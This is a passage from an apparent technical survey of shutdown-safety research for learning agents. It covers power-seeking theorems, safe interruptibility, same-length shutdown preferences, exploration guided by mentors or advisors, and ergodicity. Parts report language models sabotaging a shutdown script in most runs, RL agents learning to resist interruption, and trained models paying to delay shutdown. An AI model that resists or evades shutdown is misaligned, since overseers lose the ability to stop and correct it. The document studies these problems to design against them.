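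The average-reward theorems describe only where an agent ends up. A robot may well pass through the centre of a room on its way, even if it has no reason to stay there. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so one that does best by ending up elsewhere must never enter it. In the video game Pac-Man, the player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by staying alive but only one by dying immediately, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

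These results don't require episodes, but they do assume a finite environment, an optimal agent, permanent shutdown and average reward. If an operator always restarts the agent, shutdown is no longer an absorbing state, so the argument about ending up there doesn't apply.

### From possible rewards to trained agents

Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, and a trained agent may not pursue the reward its developers chose. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

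Suppose a trained agent reaches a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. It can shut down, which brings a reward once, or go on to states it can visit repeatedly. If shutdown is best under some goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the repeatable states gives a new goal under which shutdown is no longer best. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the agent saw neither state in training. If n states allow such a swap, then among the goals that fit the training and favour one choice over the other, at least n out of every n+1 favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

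The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the repeatable state is above 1. If the agent reaches that state k steps later than it could have reached shutdown, and then stays there, the condition is

γᵏ/(1−γ) > 1

At γ = 0.99, the state can be up to 458 steps further away. The limit falls to 21 steps at γ = 0.9, and at γ = 0.5 the agent must reach the state immediately. At γ = 0, no state qualifies, so the theorem gives no prediction.

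Krakovna and Kramar convert a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal. They list this among the simplifications that need further work, and it is the assumption critics find least plausible.

### Do the theorems predict real behaviour?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training affects behaviour in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. An agent could likewise learn from other requests that it should comply with a new request to shut down. This is a good objection for language models, which generalise from related cases. The objection is less reassuring if training includes few shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that adding more would be worthwhile.

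Another objection is to counting states at all. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and there are nine others, the counting argument makes Dreamland best for 91% of reward functions. Designers could then make an agent harmless just by adding enough states to Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would value all those states alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do.

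Dreamland shows that the result depends on how one divides the world into states. Counting the outcomes that a goal might plausibly distinguish would probably still favour running, because a running agent can bring about many more of them than one that is off. The theorems don't establish how large that advantage would be.

Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises its own reward, not the shuffled versions. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers try to choose good rewards, but reply that these may be hard to specify. Some common choices are even worse than a random shuffle, such as all-positive rewards, which give an agent a reason never to end a run.

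In experiments, some language models resisted shutdown, but explicit instructions reduced the resistance. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over everything else. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply was enough to eliminate the resistance in three models.

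Thorstad reads this mostly as evidence that clear instructions work. The study also included no harmful task, and it tested language models under instructions rather than optimal policies, so it doesn't confirm the theorems. But much of the resistance seems to have come from a conflict between finishing the work and stopping. A continuing task always has unfinished work, so that conflict never goes away.

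### Interruptions that leave no trace in learning

Safe interruptibility addresses the problem through the learning algorithm. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the robot treats those interruptions as part of its task, its average reward for outdoor work is only about 0.5 per attempt, even before counting the time it takes to go out. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

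The remedy is to change the agent's action and leave its observations alone. When someone interrupts the agent, it temporarily follows an interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. The agent's overall behaviour in state s is then

π′(a|s) = θI(s)π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))π(a|s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the interruption policy, I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys it.

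An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions, despite all the interruptions it has experienced. The comparison starts from the situation the interrupted agent has reached. The strong version requires the difference in value between the two policies to go to zero, while the weak version requires only the long-run average of that difference to do so.

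Two standard algorithms differ on this. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, they update their estimate for the action towards these targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best action in s′).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the value of the action the agent actually takes in s′).

An interruption changes the action the agent takes, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. In an example by Orseau and Armstrong with γ = 0.5, staying in one state earns 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total. Alternating between that state and a second one earns 1 per step, worth 2, but an interruption in the second state forces an action that earns 0. Q-learning's target for entering the second state is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, with or without an interruption. If the agent can continue optimally after the interruption, the forced action is worth 1, and Sarsa's target drops to 1.5. When interruptions happen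 at least half the time, Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted.

Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the modified version samples an action from its own policy and uses that action's value in the update, regardless of what the agent actually did.

### The schedule and what it costs

The agent also has to learn what it could have done in the states where people interrupt it. If θ is always 1, it never gets to try its own actions there. In the two-state example, an agent that starts with an estimate of 0 for the action it can't try would undervalue the second state and avoid it, which is the bias the method should prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise towards 1 gradually, while the rate of random exploration, ε, falls towards 0. One suitable schedule, for the n-th visit to a state, is

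ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

with c and c′ above 0 and no greater than 1.

On each visit to an interrupted state, the agent tries any given action with probability at least ε(1−θ)/m = cc′/(mn), where m is the number of actions and n is the number of visits so far. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often, but the tries can be very rare. With four actions and c = c′ = 1, the formula guarantees an average of only about 3.6 tries of each action in the first million visits.

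On this schedule, the agent ignores 10% of stop signals on the 100th visit and 1% on the 10,000th. If the signal is on at every visit, the agent has ignored about 200 signals by the 10,000th visit, and the total grows without limit. Another schedule depends on time alone, with θ = 1 − c′/log t. At c′ = 1, the agent still ignores about 5% of stop signals after a billion steps. Smaller values of c′ make it obey more often but slow its learning.

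Safe interruptibility therefore guarantees something about what the agent learns, not that a stop button always works. In states where ignoring one signal could be fatal, the designer should set θ to 1 and accept that the agent may learn to avoid those states.

The theorem for Q-learning also assumes a finite, communicating environment, where the agent can get from any state to any other. A shutdown that dismantles the robot violates this assumption, though a temporary stop can satisfy it. The theorem requires step sizes to shrink over time, so it doesn't cover a continual learner with a fixed step size. Even for that learner, at least with a table of values, the target of each Q-learning update doesn't depend on whether an interruption changed the next action.

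Orseau and Armstrong extended the weak version to a theoretical agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent acts on the first model in a fixed list that fits its experience, and occasionally starts a burst of random actions. It starts about 1,000 bursts in its first million steps, and they lengthen to about 14 steps. This version doesn't assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, but it covers only how well the agent acts from the situation it has reached, so it doesn't protect against exploration that destroys the agent.

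The definition leaves out things an operator might want. It assumes that the reward is correct apart from the effect of interruptions. It also makes the agent act as though nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that is shut down for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. Its operators would want it to finish or secure its work beforehand, which may need a completely different method. Planned maintenance is normal in long deployments, so the lack of preparation is a serious gap for continuing tasks.

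### Several agents and other algorithms

In 2017, El Mhamdi and colleagues extended safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together. Their version, dynamic safe interruptibility, requires that interruptions neither prevent exploration nor affect how each agent updates its estimates. It doesn't require the agents to reach an optimal policy, which makes it a better fit for agents that never stop learning.

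Suppose two robots each earn 1 if they lift a table together and nothing if only one lifts, while working alone earns 0.6. If operators interrupt one robot half the time, the other's average reward for lifting falls to 0.5, so it learns to work alone even though nobody has interrupted it. Q-learning doesn't prevent this, because the interruptions change the second robot's reward. A robot that observes both actions can keep separate estimates for lifting with and without its partner's help, and interruptions don't bias either estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that suitable learning rules are safe for agents that observe all the actions, but not for agents that observe only their own. Agents that observe only their own actions can become safe if they can detect when another agent is interrupted and discard those steps.

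In 2021, Langlois and Everitt studied the broader question of how learning algorithms respond when something changes their chosen actions. Q-learning ignores the changes, but methods that select whole policies by their reward learn to avoid changes that reduce it. Population-based training similarly rewarded foresight that γ = 0 should have excluded. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) groups this work with Orseau and Armstrong's, but it studies agents that could evade shutdown and choose not to, without an outside mechanism overriding their actions.

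Experimental results agree with the theory on Q-learning. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 test by Leike and colleagues in which Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could be made safe. Developers mostly train language-model agents with policy gradients, so the best-established guarantee, the one for Q-learning, doesn't cover them.

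### Preferences only between runs of the same length

A different proposal, from Thornley, changes what the agent wants. In 2024, Thornley proved that an agent that has a complete ranking of outcomes and meets some other conditions will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button whenever it prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down also gives the agent information. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when told to, and an agent that cares about people's wishes could do likewise. Thornley's proposal, however, is meant for agents that may not care about those wishes.

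The proposal is to train an agent to have preferences only between trajectories (complete runs) that last the same time before shutdown. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them. The trained agent should therefore work well for any given run length but have no preference about how long the run lasts.

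In the real world, an agent can rarely choose a length with certainty. Given some further conditions, Thornley proves that an agent with such preferences chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X|l) > Σ u(Y|l)

where both options could lead to the same finite set of lengths l, the sums run over those lengths, and u(X|l) is how well the agent expects to do under X if shutdown comes at l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear. For example, suppose an agent can pay a small cost to make an early shutdown less likely:

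| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if it is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Pay to delay it | 9 | 19 | 10% | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary agent pays because that raises its expected score, but an agent that follows the sum doesn't, because paying makes it worse off at either length. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes.

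The definition of shutdown matters a great deal for an agent that runs for years. The agent has no reason to spend time recharging if a flat battery counts as shutdown, but it does if a flat battery only means that it scores badly until somebody turns it off.

### Training on groups of short runs

Thornley and colleagues train these preferences by grouping short runs, called mini-episodes, into a longer meta-episode. The agent faces the same small grid each time, and shutdown comes after a set number of steps unless the agent presses a button that delays it. Collecting a coin of value c in the i-th mini-episode earns

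λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length.

With two lengths, λ = 0.9 and 32 mini-episodes, an agent that always picks the same length and collects the maximum earns a total of about 15.9. One that picks at random with equal probability earns about 32.7 on average. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could earn slightly more, about 32.9, by strictly alternating. The researchers don't want the agent to make a definite choice each time, so they prevent it from remembering or observing earlier mini-episodes. They prove that, under this restriction, any policy that maximises expected reward over a meta-episode chooses the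 lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

The method therefore needs a world reset and a memory break after every mini-episode, but a reward cut-off only at the end of the meta-episode. It also needs an algorithm that can learn to choose at random. Standard Q-learning can't, so the researchers use policy gradients, which the results on safe interruptibility don't cover.

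The first tests trained simple agents separately on each grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. It measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected for its chosen length. It measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often.

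| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new training | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The neural networks became more useful on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from learning the training grids too closely. But this measure of usefulness doesn't count what the agent gives up by choosing a short run. In one grid, the agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. A fully neutral agent averages 3, while an ordinary one gets 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 51 and 100. Thorstad argues that this loss can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They expect the problem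 to be smaller in realistic settings, where agents would follow the sum rule instead of picking a length at random, but had not tested this.

Later experiments, reported in a 2026 forum post also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether language models would pay to influence shutdown. The models were trained on questions whose outcomes were certain, then tested on questions involving probabilities, as in the example above. Training lowered the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

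This is clear progress, since the models had never trained on such questions, but it is far from a guarantee in an endless task. A model that paid with a probability of 0.30 at each independent opportunity would have a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten opportunities. Always choosing the model's most likely answer would reduce this risk substantially. The Llama model also generalized too broadly and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length.

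### When no length is given

In a continuing task, shutdown could come after any number of steps or never. The sum over lengths can then be infinite for both options, and an infinite sum can't rank them. Thornley's solution is to choose the scale of u for each length carefully. For example, one could multiply the total reward up to length l by γˡ. If the reward r at each step doesn't depend on when shutdown will come, the sum becomes

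Σ γˡ(r₁ + … + r_l) = (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …)/(1−γ)

This is the ordinary discounted sum, up to a constant factor, except that it counts the reward the agent would receive at each step if it were still running. The agent behaves as though shutdown had a fixed chance of 1−γ per step that nothing could change. Same-length preferences can therefore extend to endless tasks, but the designer has to choose γ. Average reward can't replace discounting here, because it would give no weight to any finite length.

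Training is harder to extend because the reward formula needs a list of available lengths and at least a rough estimate of the best score for each. A designer could group the lengths, for example by week, but the agent could then earn more by delaying shutdown from Monday to Sunday of the same week. It is more practical to train on short runs and hope that the preferences carry over to a long deployment. The experiments show that the preferences carry over to new tasks, but they have not yet shown that the preferences last for months.

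Long deployments also give an agent time to create other agents. Same-length preferences don't prevent this if it helps at every possible length. The forum post argues that exact copies would share the preferences, and that the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its attempts, since hiding them would help only by delaying shutdown. That argument is weaker if the agent can hide its attempts without sacrificing anything, or can use a different model that someone else trained.

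A continual learner may also learn from ordinary rewards during deployment to prefer longer runs again. Its developers could repeat the special training in a simulator, hiding the agent's notes so that it couldn't alternate between run lengths. They would then need to check that the agent still has no preference about run length when it gets its notes back.

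## Learning when mistakes cannot be reset

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try some actions before it knows whether they are safe. Theorists measure the cost with regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a better policy, usually the best one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula for K episodes:

Regret(K) = Σ [V*(sₖ) − V(sₖ, πₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K

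Here sₖ is the state in which episode k starts, V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and V(sₖ, πₖ) is the expected total reward of πₖ, the policy the agent used. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, so the average regret per episode approaches zero.

Each episode starts afresh, so a disaster in one does not carry over to the next. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) proves a result about the least regret any algorithm can achieve, using an example in which an invalid first action sends the agent to a "cemetery" state with no reward for the rest of the episode. Suppose only one of ten first actions is valid and an episode has 100 steps, each worth 1. An agent that tries the actions in turn wastes 4.5 episodes on average, or 450 in reward, before it finds the valid one, and makes no such mistake afterward. Over 10,000 episodes,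 that is 0.045% of the total reward. Without resets, the agent has a 90% chance of losing all future reward with its first action.

### Two untried actions

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) reduces the problem to two possible worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 per step and action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

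If the environment resets after every H steps, the agent can pick an action at random in the first episode. It has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly and losing H, but from the second episode on it knows which action is right. Its expected regret is therefore H/2, however many episodes follow.

Suppose the agent cannot reset, and let p be the probability that its first action is a. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both worlds. It falls into the trap with probability 1−p in one world and p in the other. These add up to 1, so any learner has at least a 50% chance of losing everything in at least one of the worlds. If the worlds are equally likely, every learner's overall chance of losing everything is exactly 50%. In the A/B world the agent could stay in A, but here no action is safe in both worlds.

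Most theorems avoid irreversible mistakes by assuming resets or a communicating environment, where the agent can undo every error. Resets are still a common assumption. *Where Should Learning Live?* (2026) analyses agents that adapt by changing text or parameters. One of its theorems assumes that every episode starts in a fresh sandbox and that the agent later finds out how every policy would have done, including those it didn't run.

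A less obvious way around the problem is to redefine regret. Kosoy points out that some episodic results don't reset the world, but compare the agent in each episode only with the best policy from the state its earlier behaviour led to. As with deviation regret, an agent in a trap then has no further regret. Algorithms that achieve low regret of this kind in general environments keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

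### Exploring to destruction

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that meeting even a very forgiving standard of success can destroy an agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the expected discounted reward from its current position approaches the best achievable from that position. The agent may do badly for any finite time, and falling into a trap doesn't count against it.

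To prove this, suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times, with bad results, and never presses it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after the 51st press. The agent never gets that reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in that world. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every computable world therefore can't stop for good after 50 presses, or after any other number. The same argument applies to every computable plan of finite length, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

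If one of those plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

(1−ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero. With probability 1, the agent is therefore either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that recurring opportunities to destroy itself eventually run out.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Without it, an agent that had found such a course of action could stop exploring. Another version of the theorem covers agents whose shortfall vanishes only on average over time. For those agents, either destruction happens or it stops being regularly accessible.

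*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, a theoretical agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strict standard if its horizon is bounded. The paper leaves open whether any agent can meet that standard with an unbounded horizon.

Being "incapacitated" need not be as bad as it sounds. Cohen and colleagues concede that a chess program can't destroy itself, yet nobody would call it incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every opportunity to destroy itself only by losing much of its general ability. That is plausible for a robot with many tools, but less so for one that is safe because its owner has fenced off a cliff.

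The demand for success in every computable environment does most of the work. An agent that is allowed to consider some possibilities too unlikely to test can stop. In another example from the paper, action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the change never comes. At γ = 0.9, an agent that tries action 1 immediately has a 25% chance of finding that it already pays. The value of trying, scaled so that the maximum is 1, is

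0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

which beats the 0.5 from never trying. If action 1 still pays nothing on step 100, the chance that it will ever pay has fallen to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should give up. In rare worlds it will miss a fortune. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great height would make him fly, and accepted never finding out.

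### Handing the exploration to someone else

Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. As in Boxed Myopic AI, it does this less often as it has less to learn. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it hands control to the mentor goes to zero. In a small test environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

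The mentor only has to avoid danger, not recognise or explain it. Letting people veto risky actions would interfere less with a successful agent, but those people would have to spot each danger as it arose. Cohen and colleagues argue that a mentor might never attempt a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it.

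Mentee's guarantee gives no rate, so a designer can't tell how long the agent will need supervision. Kosoy's method gives rates for both regret and supervision, but in a much smaller world with finitely many states and actions. The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how a human advisor behaves. At each step, the agent acts or delegates to the advisor, and then observes the result.

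The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- The advisor takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε.

An advisor can meet these conditions and still perform poorly. If the world has no traps, for example, even an advisor who acts at random meets them. The agent is meant to do better than the advisor, so delegating every step wouldn't give low regret.

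The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, which leaves a small risk of discarding the true one.

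Regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, is at most proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). Making the effective horizon 16 times as long therefore halves the bound on the share of reward lost and doubles the number of delegations.

The constants are large, however. If the paper's unspecified constant is 1, the bound is vacuous until the effective horizon exceeds about 64 million steps for a problem with ten hypotheses, four actions, an advisor who chooses a best action 10% of the time, and recoverable mistakes that lose about one step's reward. The designer also has to choose γ in advance, because the agent's caution depends on it.

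MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, reports in *New paper* (2019) that, under further assumptions, the approach can also keep an agent away from states in which someone has tampered with its rewards or advice. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes the conditions to cover a harder problem, a danger that the advisor couldn't avert alone. The advisor has to be fully careful only in safe states, and may lose some long-term value while a catastrophe is pending. The regret bound then depends on how fast the advisor loses value and how long the best policy needs to end the danger.

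### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

Nobody can list every hypothesis about the real world, and an agent there may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity instead. They describe each situation x by n numbers, and let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, they assume that

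|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

In words, advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. L sets how quickly it goes stale.

The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over T steps, which is its chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The researchers want total regret to approach zero as T grows, because average regret per step could approach zero even if a catastrophe occurred.

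Similarity alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 0.005%. The safe action varies at random between sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of those. Each error carries little risk, but the agent's chance of surviving the run is only about 0.001%, while the mentor is certain to survive. Plaut and colleagues prove the general result that if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question goes to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1.

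The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, checks the candidates against the mentor at random intervals, and usually follows one with a high weight. But it asks the mentor first if the mentor has not already answered with the same action in a nearby situation. The random checks keep wrong actions rare, and asking when no nearby answer matches limits the loss from each one. Up to logarithms and constants, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

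The 2024 paper left open whether an agent that survives without resets could also earn a high reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that it can, even with infinitely many states, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They start the agent and the mentor in the same state and compare the rewards each would earn on its own path. An agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided therefore accumulates regret at every later step.

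The proof splits this regret into the part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor would and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. It treats a step towards worse states as a kind of catastrophe. If an algorithm keeps its total regret below r for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the similarity assumption, it loses at most (T+1)r in reward. If r shrinks to zero as T grows, so does the average loss per step.

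Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table gives the resulting share of steps with a question, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Share after a million steps | Share after a billion steps | Steps until the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

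These are upper bounds, so an agent in a friendly environment might need far fewer questions. But when each situation is described by 100 numbers, the bounds guarantee almost nothing within any realistic deployment. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions.

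The mentor only has to show what they would do in the current situation. They need not act optimally, but the agent inherits their faults. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each step has a 63% chance of causing one within a million steps, and the theorem then guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one has no guarantee of outperforming its mentor, since it never uses the rewards. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide an almost perfectly safe mentor for some application, it may be better not to build that application.

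The algorithms also need to know T. The 2025 paper proposes the standard remedy of restarting with T doubled whenever the run outlasts it. This can't make the total risk of an endless run approach zero, because when the mentor is perfectly safe, later steps can't offset the risk the agent took at the start. A designer can still keep the total small by making the first T large. For n = 1, again leaving out logarithms, the bounds for all the stretches between restarts add up to about six times the first bound.

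### Safe in the limit

Boxed Myopic AI's safety theorem holds only after some unspecified number of episodes. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, a forum post, argues that nobody can guarantee with probability 1 that an agent is safe for its whole life, even if it correctly learns what people want from evidence. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays could, in principle, flip exactly the bits in its memory that produce this sequence, and the chance of this is minute but not zero.

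The post still treats safety in the limit as achievable, because over a long run the share of flipped bits settles at a tiny value that a competent learner should be able to handle. Its author was willing to accept the risk from cosmic rays and wanted to know which guarantee researchers should aim for instead.

Kosoy replied that delegative reinforcement learning already offers more than safety in the limit, because its regret bound applies at a given discount factor. Another commenter objected that the post's title implies researchers cannot prove such guarantees, when they only have not done so yet. This commenter expected a bound for value learning in an MDP under which the agent is within ε of optimal by time T with probability at least 1−δ.

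The two critics have the stronger argument. Probability 1 is too strict a standard for any physical machine, and a theorem about the limit does not rule out a disaster in the first week. A bound with stated values of T, ε and δ would be more useful to an operator. The thread's other disagreement is harder to resolve. The commenter who expected such a bound doubted that anyone could prove more than safety in the limit for general environments. Kosoy thought more could be proved, assuming the advisor's path never strays too far from the best one, measured by the time needed to get back. One reply was that getting back is usually impossible in the real world. Kosoy answered that most superficially reasonable actions have no very important irreversible consequences, so the assumption holds approximately.

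Kosoy also suggested keeping the agent's behaviour statistically close to the advisor's. If the advisor loses long-term value only slowly, an agent that stays close enough should too. Developers of language models already keep their agents close to a model that predicts trusted behaviour. However, *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* finds that closeness no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the agent is kept close to a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy instead of the policy itself. A deployed agent would normally have only such a prediction of its advisor.

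### The average run and the single run

Most of these bounds concern expected regret, an average over many possible runs. If the expected loss is 1% of the reward, every run might lose 1%, or one run in a hundred might lose everything and the rest nothing. The difference matters to an operator with a single irreplaceable machine.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average over many runs at one moment equals the average over time in a single endless run. In their main example, a player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction α of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails subtracts 40%. If the player stakes everything (α = 1), each toss multiplies their wealth by 1.5 or 0.6.

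Expected wealth grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player sees about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.95). Only 14% of players are ahead after 100 rounds and about 0.01% after 1,000, so the average grows only because a few players become enormously rich.

| Fraction staked | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
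|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 1 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

Staking everything maximises expected wealth but loses money over time. In a single long run, wealth grows fastest when the stake is a quarter of current wealth. The algorithm PPO learned a policy that also lost money over time. According to Baumann and colleagues, optimising average reward instead doesn't help, because it still means taking an expectation over runs before comparing policies.

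Their other example is a delivery robot with two routes. The direct route earns 90 points per trip but carries a 1% risk that someone destroys the robot, and the safe route earns 80. For a single trip, the direct route is better, at about 89 points on average. But a robot that always takes the direct route will complete only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed. From the 23rd trip on, always taking the safe route gives a higher expected total.

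Expected reward ranks the robot's routes correctly when it is added up over the robot's whole life. The mistake comes from scoring each trip as though it began with a new robot, as an episode with a reset does. The coin game is different because even the expected total over the whole run is misleading for a single player.

Whether expected value is the wrong goal also depends on who bears the losses. A company that pools the earnings of a thousand robots can replace the few it loses, and will earn close to the expected amount per robot. A regulator counting injuries across all robots also cares about the expected total, because one owner's good luck doesn't cancel another's accident.

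Researchers have tried three ways to train an agent for a single run. The first has the agent learn from changes in a transformed total, which in the coin game would be the logarithm of wealth. The second, used in *Beyond expected value* (2025), adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. The third repeats the same choice many times within one training episode, so that gains and losses compound. All three improved results in the coin game, but researchers have tested them only on simple tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

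None of these methods can be used as a safety rule without changes. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent that maximises expected log wealth would refuse any action that risks total ruin, however small the risk. If every available action carries that risk, the agent has no way to choose among them.

### Whether requests for help would fade in deployment

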